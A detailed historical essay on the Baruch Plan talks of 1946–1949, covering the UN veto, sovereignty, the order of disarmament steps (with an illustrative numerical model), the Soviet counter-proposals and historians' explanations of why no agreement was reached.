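Removing the veto would have added less. If no permanent member supported Ruritania, none would veto action against it. If the Soviet Union supported it, the other members could outvote the Soviet Union in the Council but would still have to consider whether it would fight. Removing the veto would therefore have made a difference only if the Soviet Union was willing to vote for Ruritania but not to go to war for it. That is quite possible, since governments often give their allies only diplomatic support.

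### The Soviet objection to majority voting

Gromyko said in July 1946 that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. The United States had taken much the same view a year earlier. Wu quotes an account of the drafting of the Charter, in which American experts looked for a way to let the Council override a permanent member. They failed because the administration would not let the United Nations send US forces into an unknown future action without American consent.

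The Americans answered that states would sign the atomic treaty freely, and that the exception applied only to atomic energy. This was a reasonable legal answer, but the United States could safely give up its veto, unlike the Soviet Union.

The Council's elected members in 1946 were Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland, and only Poland was a Soviet ally. A decision needed seven of the eleven votes. Without a veto, the Soviet Union and Poland could have blocked a decision only if three other members also withheld their votes. If Baruch wanted a simple majority, as Atomic Archive writes, they would have needed four others. The United States could usually expect support from Britain, France, China, Brazil and Mexico. Together, these six countries had enough votes to block any decision under either rule.

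Baruch sought support before the Commission had met. Australia's foreign minister cabled his prime minister on 12 June that Baruch had privately expressed a wish to work closely with Australia (Evatt (1946), in *Evatt to Chifley*). Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the Commission's ten-to-none vote in December a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The Soviet government could take the same result as a sign of how future votes would go.

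The American majority was not automatic, however. In early November, Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most of the important votes, but "rule by American allies" exaggerates how obedient those allies were.

The Soviet objection was strongest on lower-stakes decisions. If the Council voted to punish the Soviet Union for building a bomb, the country could still rely on its army. But it could hardly threaten war each time the Authority refused it a licence, gave another country more fuel or rejected a site for a power station. It might have lost such votes year after year, and under the July memorandum it could not have vetoed the enforcement of those decisions either.

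A veto inside the Authority would not have been a good solution, because any great power could then have stopped work in every other country. The consultants' idea of writing the distribution of plants into the treaty was more promising. Each government would have known before it signed what it would get, and the Authority would have had fewer important decisions to make by majority vote.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans missed a chance to find out which cases the Soviets meant, and that doing so would have moved the argument to a less sensitive subject than the Security Council. She blames Baruch's firmness, but he had resigned that January.

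### Three meanings of sovereignty

Baruch told the Commission that people would not accept "mouthings about narrow sovereignty", which he called a new name for isolationism. The word "sovereignty" covered at least three different complaints.

When Gromyko defended the veto, sovereignty meant the voting power to stop other governments from making decisions about a permanent member's security without its consent. The United States had wanted the same protection for its armed forces in 1945.

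In the dispute over inspection, "veto" referred to a government's right to decide who entered its territory. The Commission proposed in December 1946 that inspectors should have free access, "unhindered by national or local authorities". The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but did not want inspectors stationed permanently in any country. In 1947 the Commission offered some protections, including a rule requiring inspectors to get a warrant or special consent for certain searches.

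Sovereignty could also mean control of industry. The Authority would have managed some of a country's most important plants, and its decisions would have affected where new power stations were built. This was a serious intrusion for the Soviet government, which planned its whole economy. American companies also had interests at stake, which Baruch's looser rules on mining partly protected. Oppenheimer had told Hancock in April that the problem was easier because nobody outside the United States yet had a vested interest in the industry.

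The complaints needed different remedies. A warrant could limit a search, but it would not help a government that kept losing votes on fuel. If Baruch had given way on the veto, foreign managers would still have run the most dangerous Soviet plants, and inspectors would still have looked for hidden ones.

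## The order of the steps

Once the Authority was fully operating, no country would have owned atomic bombs, fissile material or the plants that make it. This would have treated the United States and the Soviet Union alike. But the transition would have taken years, and one country might have opened its territory or given up its weapons before the other had done anything comparable. If the agreement had then collapsed, the country that went first would have been worse off than if it had never signed.

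Barnard and colleagues treated the transition separately from the design of the system. They wrote that the order and timing of the steps might be "decisive for the acceptability" of the controls, but would not affect whether the controls worked. They therefore left most of the order to the negotiators. But governments join a plan at its beginning. A government that expects to lose badly if the plan collapses halfway through may refuse to start, however fair the finished system would be.

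### How stages entered the American plan

The consultants' first draft covered little of the transition beyond a survey of raw materials, and Bush, Conant and Groves wanted more. According to Wu, Bush argued that the Soviet Union, with its large army, would be the stronger side if the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step. Groves wanted explicit stages that would show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson, like Bush the previous November, saw the early stages as a test of good faith.

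The consultants reluctantly added a section on stages, mainly because somebody else would have written it if they had refused. They accepted that the change had to be orderly, but thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan.

In that section, Barnard and colleagues promised that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The promise was meant to reassure Americans, but the State Department published it, so Soviet leaders could read it too.

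### Who would lose from a collapse

The American plan began with sharing information, which Acheson's committee described in four stages. The United States would explain enough theory during the talks for other governments to judge the proposals, and provide most of the remaining science once the Authority existed. It would share industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and disclose the design of the bomb last.

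The committee estimated that the theory disclosed during the talks might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year programme. But in December 1945 seven scientists had sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets into three classes and recommended releasing two of them, at once or eventually, even without an international agreement. Everything the consultants wanted to disclose for the talks was either in those two classes or already public.

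The Authority's first major job would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under control. This made technical sense because all the later accounts depended on knowing where the ore was. But Zaidi and Dafoe call the early survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would reveal secret information before the United States had given up much, so the Americans could abandon the process and lose little.

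The survey could have hurt the Soviet Union whatever it found. If the country had little uranium, the Americans would have learned that its bomb programme was likely to be slow. If it had plenty, they would have learned where the mines were.

Inspection and the transfer of plants would come next. Last, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, which Baruch offered only after an adequate system of control was operating effectively. Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and then set up controls.

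| Step | Who would be worse off if the deal then collapsed |
|---|---|
| **American order** | |
| The United States explains the theory during the talks | The United States, slightly, because a rival might save up to a year |
| The Authority surveys uranium and thorium | The Soviet Union, because its reserves would be known and the Americans would still have their bombs |
| Inspectors gain wide access | The Soviet Union, because the Americans could use the findings to choose targets |
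| The Authority takes over Oak Ridge and Hanford | Neither by much, because the plants would still be on American soil |
| The Authority opens similar plants abroad | The United States, because other countries could seize the plants they hosted |
| The United States disposes of its bombs | The United States, because its rivals might by then be able to make bombs as quickly |
| **Soviet order** | |
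| The United States destroys its bombs | The United States, because it would have no bombs and no inspectors in the Soviet Union |
| Governments set up the survey and inspection | Both, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets and the Americans would have no bombs |

Under the American order of steps, the Soviet Union would have faced its main losses early and the United States near the end.

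Barnard and colleagues left room for a more balanced order. They suggested that the Authority might need to start keeping accounts at the American production plants in its earliest days, which would have helped Moscow estimate how many new bombs the United States could make. Acheson's committee also wrote that the plan neither required nor ruled out a halt to American bomb production at the outset. An early halt would have given the Soviet Union something in return for the survey without requiring the United States to give up any bombs it already had, but Baruch put the halt at the end.

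### The stockpile and the Bikini tests

The American government had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, according to figures it kept secret at the time and disclosed later. The two Bikini tests in July 1946 used up a large share of the stock, and the first took place seventeen days after Baruch's speech. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained that the United States was still producing bombs while it proposed to control them.

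The United States had so few bombs that its plants mattered more than its stockpile. If it had destroyed all nine bombs and the deal had then collapsed, it could have made more at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. The Soviet order of steps was therefore less dangerous to the Americans than it sounded, although they would still have been without bombs for a time while the Soviet Union kept its army.

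The length of that period would have depended on what "destruction" meant. In the second year of the talks, the Soviet side proposed destroying all finished and unfinished weapons. The Americans answered that the real danger was the fissile material inside. A country that took its bombs apart but kept the material could rebuild them fairly quickly. Wu reports that the Soviet side agreed not to destroy the material, but its proposal did not cover what would happen to it. The Commission could not agree on a definition of "destruction".

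### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, criticised the order of steps in the American plan in a letter to Truman dated 23 July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards immediately, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue the game. Wallace thought that Americans in the same position would have made a counter-proposal for the record and worked on a bomb.

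He asked for a treaty with a definite sequence of events. He also listed the Bikini tests and continued bomb production among the actions that might make other countries doubt American talk of peace.

Truman had asked Wallace for his views. In a private note of 17 September, published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman recalled telling his staff that he had received "a great political document". The Department of Commerce released the letter the next day because it seemed likely to leak, according to a newspaper report, *Wallace Again* (1946). Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September, after a wider quarrel over policy towards the Soviet Union.

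Baruch met Wallace and then attacked him in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* (1946) reported Baruch's claim that Wallace had admitted his errors but would not sign a correction. But according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Wallace did not believe he had misinterpreted the plan, and he blamed the deadlock on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance.

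Wallace had described Baruch's proposal unfairly. Baruch's June speech had proposed that the Authority's charter fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next, and an American memorandum added that the charter should specify when atomic weapons would become illegal. The United States was therefore not claiming the right to decide everything for itself once a survey had revealed the Soviet Union's position. But nobody had written the terms of the stages, and the Americans could still have withdrawn after the survey and kept their bombs, so Wallace was largely right that the Soviet Union would have been exposed first.

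Wallace also left out a strong Soviet bargaining advantage, the Red Army. Elsewhere in the same letter, he warned that it would promptly occupy continental Europe if the United States attacked Soviet cities. The same army had led Bush to insist on stages.

### The American reply

Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. In October, Baruch asked why America alone should disarm "in the cause of good will". Under the Soviet sequence, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for promises to negotiate controls and not to build a bomb in the meantime, with no inspectors to check that no one was building one. According to Wu, the Soviet side itself recognised that nothing could guarantee a later agreement on control.

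This was a strong objection to the Soviet order, but the American order also required trust. The Soviet Union would have admitted surveyors and inspectors in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

In private, American officials were less committed to that promise than the public believed. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation to the Atomic ...* (1946) records a discussion between Baruch's team and senior officers on 22 August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its bombs, only to disposing of them under the terms of a treaty. He thought the public's belief that the country had agreed to destroy them might be dangerous. Baruch had encouraged that belief in June, when he said America stood ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument". Hancock told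 the officers the delegation had not yet decided whether any bombs should be left in the world.

Baruch's advisers also discussed who would decide that a stage was complete. General Kenney suggested the Military Staff Committee, which represented the armed forces of the Security Council's permanent members. He liked the idea partly because the committee reported to the Council, so the veto would remain. Eberstadt called this a very good suggestion, at least for certain conditions. While Baruch was publicly refusing to let any country use a veto to escape punishment, his advisers were considering one that the United States could have used to delay its own disarmament.

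The Commission recommended in December that it supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. This would have removed the American veto, but the Soviet Union would have had to rely on a body that usually voted with the United States.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a completed deal is worth 5 to each side and no deal is worth 0. If the deal collapses after the survey, the Soviet side loses 4. If it collapses after American disarmament, the American side loses 8.

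Let p be the chance of completion, as judged by the side that has to go first. Under the American order, the Soviet side should start only if its expected gain is positive:

5p − 4(1 − p) > 0, so p > 4/9, or about 44 per cent

Under the Soviet order, the American side has more to lose:

5p − 8(1 − p) > 0, so p > 8/13, or about 62 per cent

If both sides think the deal has a 40 per cent chance of being completed, neither should go first, even though both would prefer the completed deal to no deal. A government's refusal to start is therefore poor evidence that it does not want the deal.

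Suppose the two sides divide the exchange into four rounds. In each round, the Soviet side opens a quarter of its territory to the survey and the American side gives up a quarter of its bombs. The Soviet side risks 1 with each step and the American side risks 2. If every completed round leaves the two sides balanced, the side that moves first can lose only the step the other has not yet matched. The Soviet side then needs p above 1/6 (about 17 per cent), and the American side needs p above 2/7 (about 29 per cent).

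The assumption that each round cancels out may be too optimistic. Suppose instead that the losses build up, and that a collapse, if it comes, is equally likely after any of the four steps. The Soviet side's average loss from a collapse is then (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 and the American side's is 5, so both figures still fall.

| Arrangement | Soviet side goes first | American side goes first |
|---|---|---|
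| One large step | 44% | 62% |
| Four steps, with losses building up | 33% | 50% |
| Four steps, with each round balanced | 17% | 29% |

Smaller steps also let each side see how the other behaves before it risks more. But they require more rounds, and each round could end in a quarrel. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing four is about 66 per cent, and of completing eight about 43 per cent.

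More rounds may also take longer. Groves told the August meeting that the transition would need at least five years even if the stages overlapped. A five-year transition starting at the beginning of 1947 would have ended after the first Soviet test, unless the treaty had stopped the Soviet programme early. Stopping it early would have required another concession from Moscow while the Americans still had bombs.

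### What could not be divided

The two sides could have split some of these steps into smaller ones. Inspectors could have started in a few regions, and the Authority could have taken over one plant at a time. If the deal had collapsed, the host government could have sent the inspectors home and taken its plants back.

Knowledge is different because nobody can return it. The survey could have covered one region at a time, but the Americans would still have known about each region after the deal ended. The Soviet Union would have kept whatever it learned about making bombs. Barnard and colleagues accepted that the first disclosures might speed up a rival's programme, and called this risk "inherent in the concept of international control". They also warned that the Authority might never come into being if governments were too cautious about releasing information. An AI agreement that began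 with sharing technical methods would have the same problem.

One way to reduce the unfairness would have been to exchange knowledge for knowledge, for example by matching each part of the survey with an American disclosure that Moscow valued. A temporary halt in bomb production would have been a less even exchange for the survey, because the Americans could have restarted production but the Soviet Union could not have made its mines secret again.

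Giving up the last bombs was also hard to do in stages, because a country that goes from nine bombs to six can still threaten an atomic attack and loses that ability only when it gives up the last one. At the August meeting, Eberstadt suggested splitting this step by having the United States hold the bombs in trust, then passing them to a United Nations force, and finally destroying them. General Cabell raised the idea of distributing the parts among several countries so that none could use a bomb alone. The others objected that a great power could veto reassembling the bombs. Even without a veto, the bombs would not be ready for instant use, and that readiness was the main reason for keeping them.

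## The Soviet proposals and the negotiations, 1946 to 1949

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko gave the Commission a much shorter plan. The Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, chaired the meeting, and his staff cabled a summary home that evening (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946). Canada and Britain spoke first and welcomed the American plan. Gromyko then proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and a way to organise the Commission's work. According to a press report of the speech, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he said that no country or group of countries could keep the secret of atomic energy indefinitely. Truman, Attlee and King had said much the same in November 1945.

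### Gromyko's convention

Governments that signed the Soviet convention would have promised:

- not to use atomic weapons in any circumstances;
- not to produce or store them;
- to destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect.

Breaking any of these promises would have been "a most serious international crime against humanity". Each government would have had six months to pass laws punishing violators severely.

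The convention left mines, enrichment plants and reactors in national hands and provided no inspectors. Nobody would have counted the American bombs beforehand, so other countries could not have checked that the United States had destroyed them all. A government could also have gone on producing fissile material as long as it said the material was for peaceful use. Acheson's objection to punishing individuals applied here too, because each government would have had to prosecute its own officials.

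Gromyko's second proposal left room for some of what was missing by calling for two committees. One would study the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would look for ways to prevent the military use of atomic energy, including how to police production, organise control and impose sanctions. The Soviet Union had therefore not ruled out controls in June 1946, but it wanted the ban first and offered no terms for the controls. Gromyko also stressed the importance of unanimity, without naming the veto.

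He gave his fullest explanation two years later, in a speech to the UN Security Council on 16 June 1948. "Before you control anything you must decide for what purpose," he said, and the only possible purpose was to ban atomic weapons. He called them weapons of aggression, designed to kill the people of great cities, and rejected the argument that a country might need them for defence. When others objected that a government might break the ban, he answered that they could say this about any treaty.

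This answer is weaker for atomic bombs than for most weapons, because a few hidden ones could matter so much. Critics had made a similar point in July 1946, when the Commission was discussing the convention. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the objection that great stocks of a prohibited weapon had existed before and during the war. The critics apparently meant poison gas, which states had agreed in 1925 not to use in war. The comparison counts only partly against Gromyko, since the armies in Europe had mostly observed that agreement. But they had also retained their gas stocks, and each side knew that the other could retaliate.

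Soviet readers could not compare the two plans. The American ambassador in Moscow reported on 22 June that the Soviet press had quoted most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet said what was in Baruch's (Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

### The summer committees

On 28 June the Commission's working committee set up a smaller group, chaired by Evatt, with members from Britain, France, Mexico, the Soviet Union and the United States. It met five times by 11 July and took no votes. The French delegation said that a ban and its guarantees were inseparable. The Soviet representative suggested that the control body might not need the power to impose sanctions, because the Security Council could take any enforcement action. Evatt thought this was legally impossible, since the Council could act only on threats to peace and could not enforce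 the everyday rules of an atomic treaty.

On 12 July, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Evatt listed three disagreements that the governments still had to settle: whether to ban atomic weapons separately or as part of a wider plan, what controls the wider plan needed, and how the controls would relate to the United Nations.

The working committee then created three more committees, for control, law and science. The legal committee drew up a list of topics but could not tell where to start until the others had decided what kind of system they wanted, and on 9 August the working committee told it to wait.

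Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places this in a closed meeting of the Security Council, but he almost certainly did so in the Commission's control committee, which met that day. The scientists' report on the feasibility of control was ready by the end of August, but they did not adopt it until 26 September. The vote was unanimous, but the Soviet member added that the information was so limited that most of the conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional".

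On 8 October the control committee accepted, again unanimously, a Canadian proposal to study the safeguards needed at each stage of production. From 15 October the members met informally about twice a week and heard from experts, and by 13 December they had a draft. This technical work was useful, and it allowed the talks to continue while Evatt's three questions remained open.

### What Moscow told its delegates

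Some of the cables Stalin and Molotov exchanged that autumn are now public, and the historian David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Molotov, who was in New York for the General Assembly, addressed his to "Druzhkov", a cover name for Stalin.

On 12 October, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who supervised the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification.

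Molotov cabled Stalin on 27 October with the four points he planned to put to the Assembly. They called for general arms reductions and gave first place to a ban on the military use of atomic energy. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control" was necessary. Holloway presumes that the timing, so soon after Skobeltsyn's letter, was not a coincidence.

In his speech on 29 October, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might be answered with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other. But his four points still did not mention international control, as the Americans pointed out. On 7 November he asked Stalin's permission to add a fifth, proposing permanent control with special inspection bodies "in the Security Council system". Stalin agreed two days later, commenting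 only that the inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate, because it would be temporary and atomic inspection would be permanent.

The new point was a real change from June, when Gromyko had left inspection to a committee. It also kept the controls under the Security Council, and therefore subject to the veto.

In early December the United States proposed its own resolution on arms reduction. Molotov advised Stalin to accept it as a basis, with changes that would make the call for a ban on atomic weapons more urgent. Stalin approved on 3 December and told Molotov which wording to insist on. Stalin advised against proposing additional clauses because he expected them to fail. The Assembly passed the resolution unanimously on 14 December, with most of Molotov's wording included.

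Stalin's foreign minister had to ask him about a single extra point, so Stalin was clearly following the talks closely. But the cables are mostly about how to present the Soviet case, and Holloway warns that they do not show that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The Assembly's resolution also left unclear how much authority the Security Council would have over the control system. The system would be "within the framework of the Security Council", as the Soviet side wanted, but the special organs running it would take their powers from the treaties that created them. The Americans could therefore argue that a treaty might give these organs their own voting rules, while Gromyko could argue that the Council remained in charge. Both sides voted for the resolution but were quarrelling over it within three weeks.

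### The vote of 30 December 1946

In November the Commission had decided to finish a report by the end of the year. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were about to leave the Security Council, and so would also leave the Commission.

Baruch presented his proposed findings and recommendations on 5 December. He accepted that any system of control had to include a ban on atomic weapons. But he argued that a convention containing only a ban could not "ensure" peaceful use or protect states that kept their promises from those that did not, according to the Russian version that Gromyko cabled to Moscow, published by the Wilson Center (1946).

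The Commission accepted the principles behind these proposals on 20 December and told its working committee to put them into the report. Gromyko's delegation took no part in the drafting, but the committee still could not agree on the paragraphs about the veto, especially the words "by veto or otherwise". The doubts must therefore have come from Poland or from governments that usually supported the United States.

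Gromyko opened the meeting on 30 December with three objections, according to a second *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). He said that the report did not clearly place the control system under the Security Council, that its veto proposals amounted to revising the Charter, and that the first step should be a decision to ban atomic weapons. He asked the Commission to set the draft aside and go through Baruch's proposals of 5 December one by one.

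The Australians were exasperated, and replied that Evatt had identified the same problems in July and that Gromyko wanted to throw away six months' work and start again. Poland looked for a way to reach a unanimous decision. Australia suggested that the two opponents abstain and say which passages they objected to. The Americans then pressed for a vote, and the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

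The Commission held this vote, although some accounts place it in the Security Council. Ten votes and two abstentions make twelve, which was the size of the Commission. The Council had only eleven members, listed by name in the record of its meeting on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947)). The Australian cable, sent on the evening of the vote, also says that the Commission voted. OSTI's *International control* dates the vote to 31 December, but that was the date of the report itself.

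The Soviet Union could not have blocked the report in the Commission even by voting against it, but the Commission's vote was not binding and only sent recommendations to the Security Council.

### The Soviet proposals of 1947

Gromyko began his reply to the report in the Security Council on 14 February 1947. On 10 March the Council unanimously passed Resolution 20, which asked the Commission to continue its work and produce a second report. All eleven members could support the resolution because it did not require them to accept the first report.

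That year the Soviet Union also proposed amending the first report so that international inspection of every existing plant that produced fissile material would begin as soon as a convention took effect. Gromyko later told the UN Security Council that his delegation had accepted two changes, so that governments would set up the inspecting agency first and inspection of the mines and plants would start at the same time. The Americans said the timing belonged to the question of stages, which the Commission could settle later, and Gromyko complained that they would not say when.

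This complaint was reasonable, since the plan put the survey of raw materials first. But the timing the Soviets proposed was also one-sided. In early 1947 the large plants were American, and the first Soviet production reactor did not start until June 1948. Inspectors would have gone straight to Oak Ridge and Hanford, while in the Soviet Union they would at first have seen mostly mines and unfinished plants.

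On 11 June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed a detailed inspection system. An international control commission would regularly inspect mines and plants that produced atomic materials or energy. It could enter the places where governments stored these materials, check the stocks, and study production as far as it needed to. It could also ask governments for information and verify their answers. If it had grounds to suspect a violation, it could carry out a special investigation.

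The table compares the two Soviet plans with the one that the Commission's majority supported by the autumn of 1947.

| Subject | Soviet plan, June 1946 | Soviet plan, June 1947 | Majority plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | Destroy within three months | Ban them in a separate convention | Dispose of them in a late stage |
| Ownership of dangerous plants | States | States | The international agency |
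| Declared plants | No inspection terms | Periodic inspection | Management by the agency, with inspection |
| Hidden plants | No terms | Special investigation if there are grounds for suspicion | Wide rights to survey and search, with limits |
| Punishment of a state | Left to a committee | Security Council, with the veto | Security Council, without the veto |

The Soviet Union kept its 1946 position on the ban and the veto in later years, but it moved a long way on inspection. Its June 1946 plan offered no inspectors, but a year later it was offering inspectors regular access to mines, plants and stocks. An American government chronology, in ICAAD's online archive, describes the 1946 plan as essentially the Soviet position in later years too, which is not accurate for inspection.

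### Why the majority said no

The United States objected that, under the June 1947 plan, the agency would not own or manage the plants and could not decide whether a country was allowed to build a new one.

According to Gromyko, nobody objected to the substance of what the plan did contain, and the other delegations generally accepted that these inspections were necessary. The majority thought inspections were not enough and still wanted the agency's own staff to run the most dangerous plants. Inspectors would have learned much less from occasional visits than from being there every day.

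The majority also criticised the rule on special investigations, which the control commission could start only when it suspected a state of breaking the convention. Uranium missing from a declared plant would have given inspectors grounds to look further. The commission would have needed outside evidence of a secret mine and reactor, such as from a defector or a foreign intelligence service.

Gromyko thought the requirement for evidence was obviously right. He asked whether anybody pictured inspectors "gallivanting about the territory of a foreign State" without a reason. He also refused to put any branch of the Soviet economy under an agency that he thought would serve American industrialists and financiers.

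The second report, dated 11 September 1947, described the agency's work in more detail, from research and mining to the storage and distribution of nuclear fuel. Gromyko dismissed it as a cruder version of the first. American representatives said that the scientists' 1946 report supported their plan, and Gromyko answered that it supported the Soviet one just as well. He was right that the scientists had not chosen between the two plans.

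Gromyko accused the Americans of avoiding agreement even when it was close. He cited, for example, a Soviet proposal to destroy atomic weapons and use their nuclear fuel "for peaceful purposes only". He said that most of the Commission had accepted this wording, then dropped it under American pressure. This is only Gromyko's account, and he was trying to blame the United States. The wording covered what would happen to the fuel but not who would hold it, and the Americans considered the fuel the real danger.

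### The talks end, 1948 to 1952

On 5 April 1948 a majority of the working committee passed a resolution stating that the Soviet proposals did not ensure effective control. Britain, France and the United States then proposed that the Commission suspend its work and refer the matter to the General Assembly. The Commission's third report reached the Security Council with a letter dated 26 May.

Gromyko told the Council in June that a change of forum would not help, because the disagreement was about the proposals themselves. He asked members to look for proposals that could serve as a basis for agreement, but in the same speech called the American plan "utterly unacceptable". On 22 June the Council voted nine to none to send the second and third reports to the Assembly. The Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine, which then held an elected seat, abstained.

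Other countries kept discussing possible compromises, such as a quota for each country's atomic production. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a November 1948 draft directive for the Soviet delegation rejected quotas unless governments also banned atomic weapons, and contrasted this position with the British and American view. More than two years after Gromyko's original speech, the delegates were still under instructions to put the ban first. The Assembly recorded its concern at the deadlock in November 1948.

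OSTI judges that the Baruch Plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947 and calls the later debate token. Neither side gave way on ownership, the veto or the timing of the ban after that date, which supports this view. But calling the debate token is a little unfair to the Soviet inspection plan, which came later and was at least specific enough to negotiate over.

By February 1949 the Commission had its staff compiling an index of its reports. It stopped work that summer, and on 29 July its chairman sent the Security Council two resolutions. The Council considered them on 16 September (UN Security Council's *446th and 447th Meetings* (1949)) and passed them to the Assembly by nine votes to none, with the same two countries abstaining. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb eighteen days earlier, but Truman had not yet announced the test.

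The Commission formally existed until 11 January 1952, when the Assembly dissolved it and created a Disarmament Commission to deal with both atomic and conventional weapons. The next day the Soviet delegation proposed that a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control take effect at the same time, according to the chronology in ICAAD's archive. The proposal still limited how far the control body could interfere.

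## Why no agreement was reached

Historians could read many of the American papers on these talks by the 1970s, but Soviet sources opened up only in the late 1980s. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) and Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) are therefore strongest on Washington. David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that his early work on Soviet policy relied on official statements, opaque military writing and information from the American government. He could say more about Stalin in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), as could Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008).

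These historians mostly agree that Stalin was unlikely to accept international control. They disagree more about the Americans, and about whether anything either side did in 1946 made much difference.

### Stalin's commitment to the bomb

The simplest explanation is that Stalin meant to have a bomb and would have refused any plan that stopped him. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with larger conventional forces. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and valued scientific exchange mainly as a way to get information from the United States.

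If this is right, we would expect Soviet diplomats to have offered only things that would not hinder the bomb project. The convention Gromyko proposed in June 1946 fits that expectation, since it provided for no inspectors. Craig and Radchenko think Moscow never expected the Americans to accept it, and wanted propaganda and perhaps some information about the American programme.

The Soviet inspection plan of June 1947 is harder to explain as propaganda. Regular visits to Soviet mines and plants would have made a secret programme harder to run, and a government interested only in propaganda could have kept repeating its demand for a ban on atomic weapons. Moscow may have made the offer because it expected a refusal, but nobody tested this by accepting it.

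Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He then added, in a remark Holloway also quotes in his article for the Wilson Center, that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". That remark leaves open what Stalin might have done if he had believed the American offer. It may also be biased, because Gromyko had spent years blaming the Americans.

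### Whether the Americans wanted a yes

Some historians put more of the blame on Washington. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), treats Baruch's plan as a propaganda ploy. A milder view, which Zaidi and Dafoe report is more common, is that Baruch's team offered as much as it thought the United States could safely give and saw no reason to try harder. If the talks failed, the United States would still have the bomb, and the team expected the country to dominate the field for decades.

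If either view is right, we would expect the Americans to have bargained little and worried a lot about who got the blame, and they did both. Baruch's advisers did not want to reject Gromyko's plan openly so early in the talks, so they told newspapers anonymously that the United States could not accept it. By September, Baruch was obsessed with small shifts in public support for his proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe think the administration had given up hope of international control by the middle of 1946 and continued the talks for propaganda. The American refusal a year later to build on the Soviet inspection plan is consistent with this.

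The claim that the Americans designed the plan to fail is harder to believe. Bernstein and Herken both accept that the consultants thought their scheme could work, and Baruch kept most of it. Offering a plan designed to fail would also have been a risky bluff, because if Gromyko had accepted it in principle and then argued about the stages, the United States would have had to negotiate the transfer of Oak Ridge to an international body or back out in public.

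"Built to risk nothing" is closer, at least for the early stages. The later stages would have put plants capable of making bomb material in other countries, which was a real risk for the United States.

### Groves's twenty years and the uranium monopoly

The longer the Americans expected to be the only country with a bomb, the more they thought they were giving up. General Groves gave various estimates, but from November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. In a memorandum of September 1944, Bush and Conant had estimated about four years. The Soviet test came almost five years after that memorandum.

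Groves expected the transition to take five years, so a treaty that took effect at the start of 1947 would have disarmed the United States around the end of 1951. If Bush and Conant's forecast was right, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb before then even without a treaty, and the United States would have been giving up a lead rather than a monopoly. If Groves's forecast was right, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted about fourteen more years.

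Groves was confident partly because he was trying to corner the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, an American and British buying organisation. In September 1944 he predicted that the United States, through the Trust, could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. In December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of uranium output and 65 per cent of the thorium supply. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore, and that using it quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". Zaidi and Dafoe write that he kept this reasoning to himself because he regarded the buying effort as a state secret.

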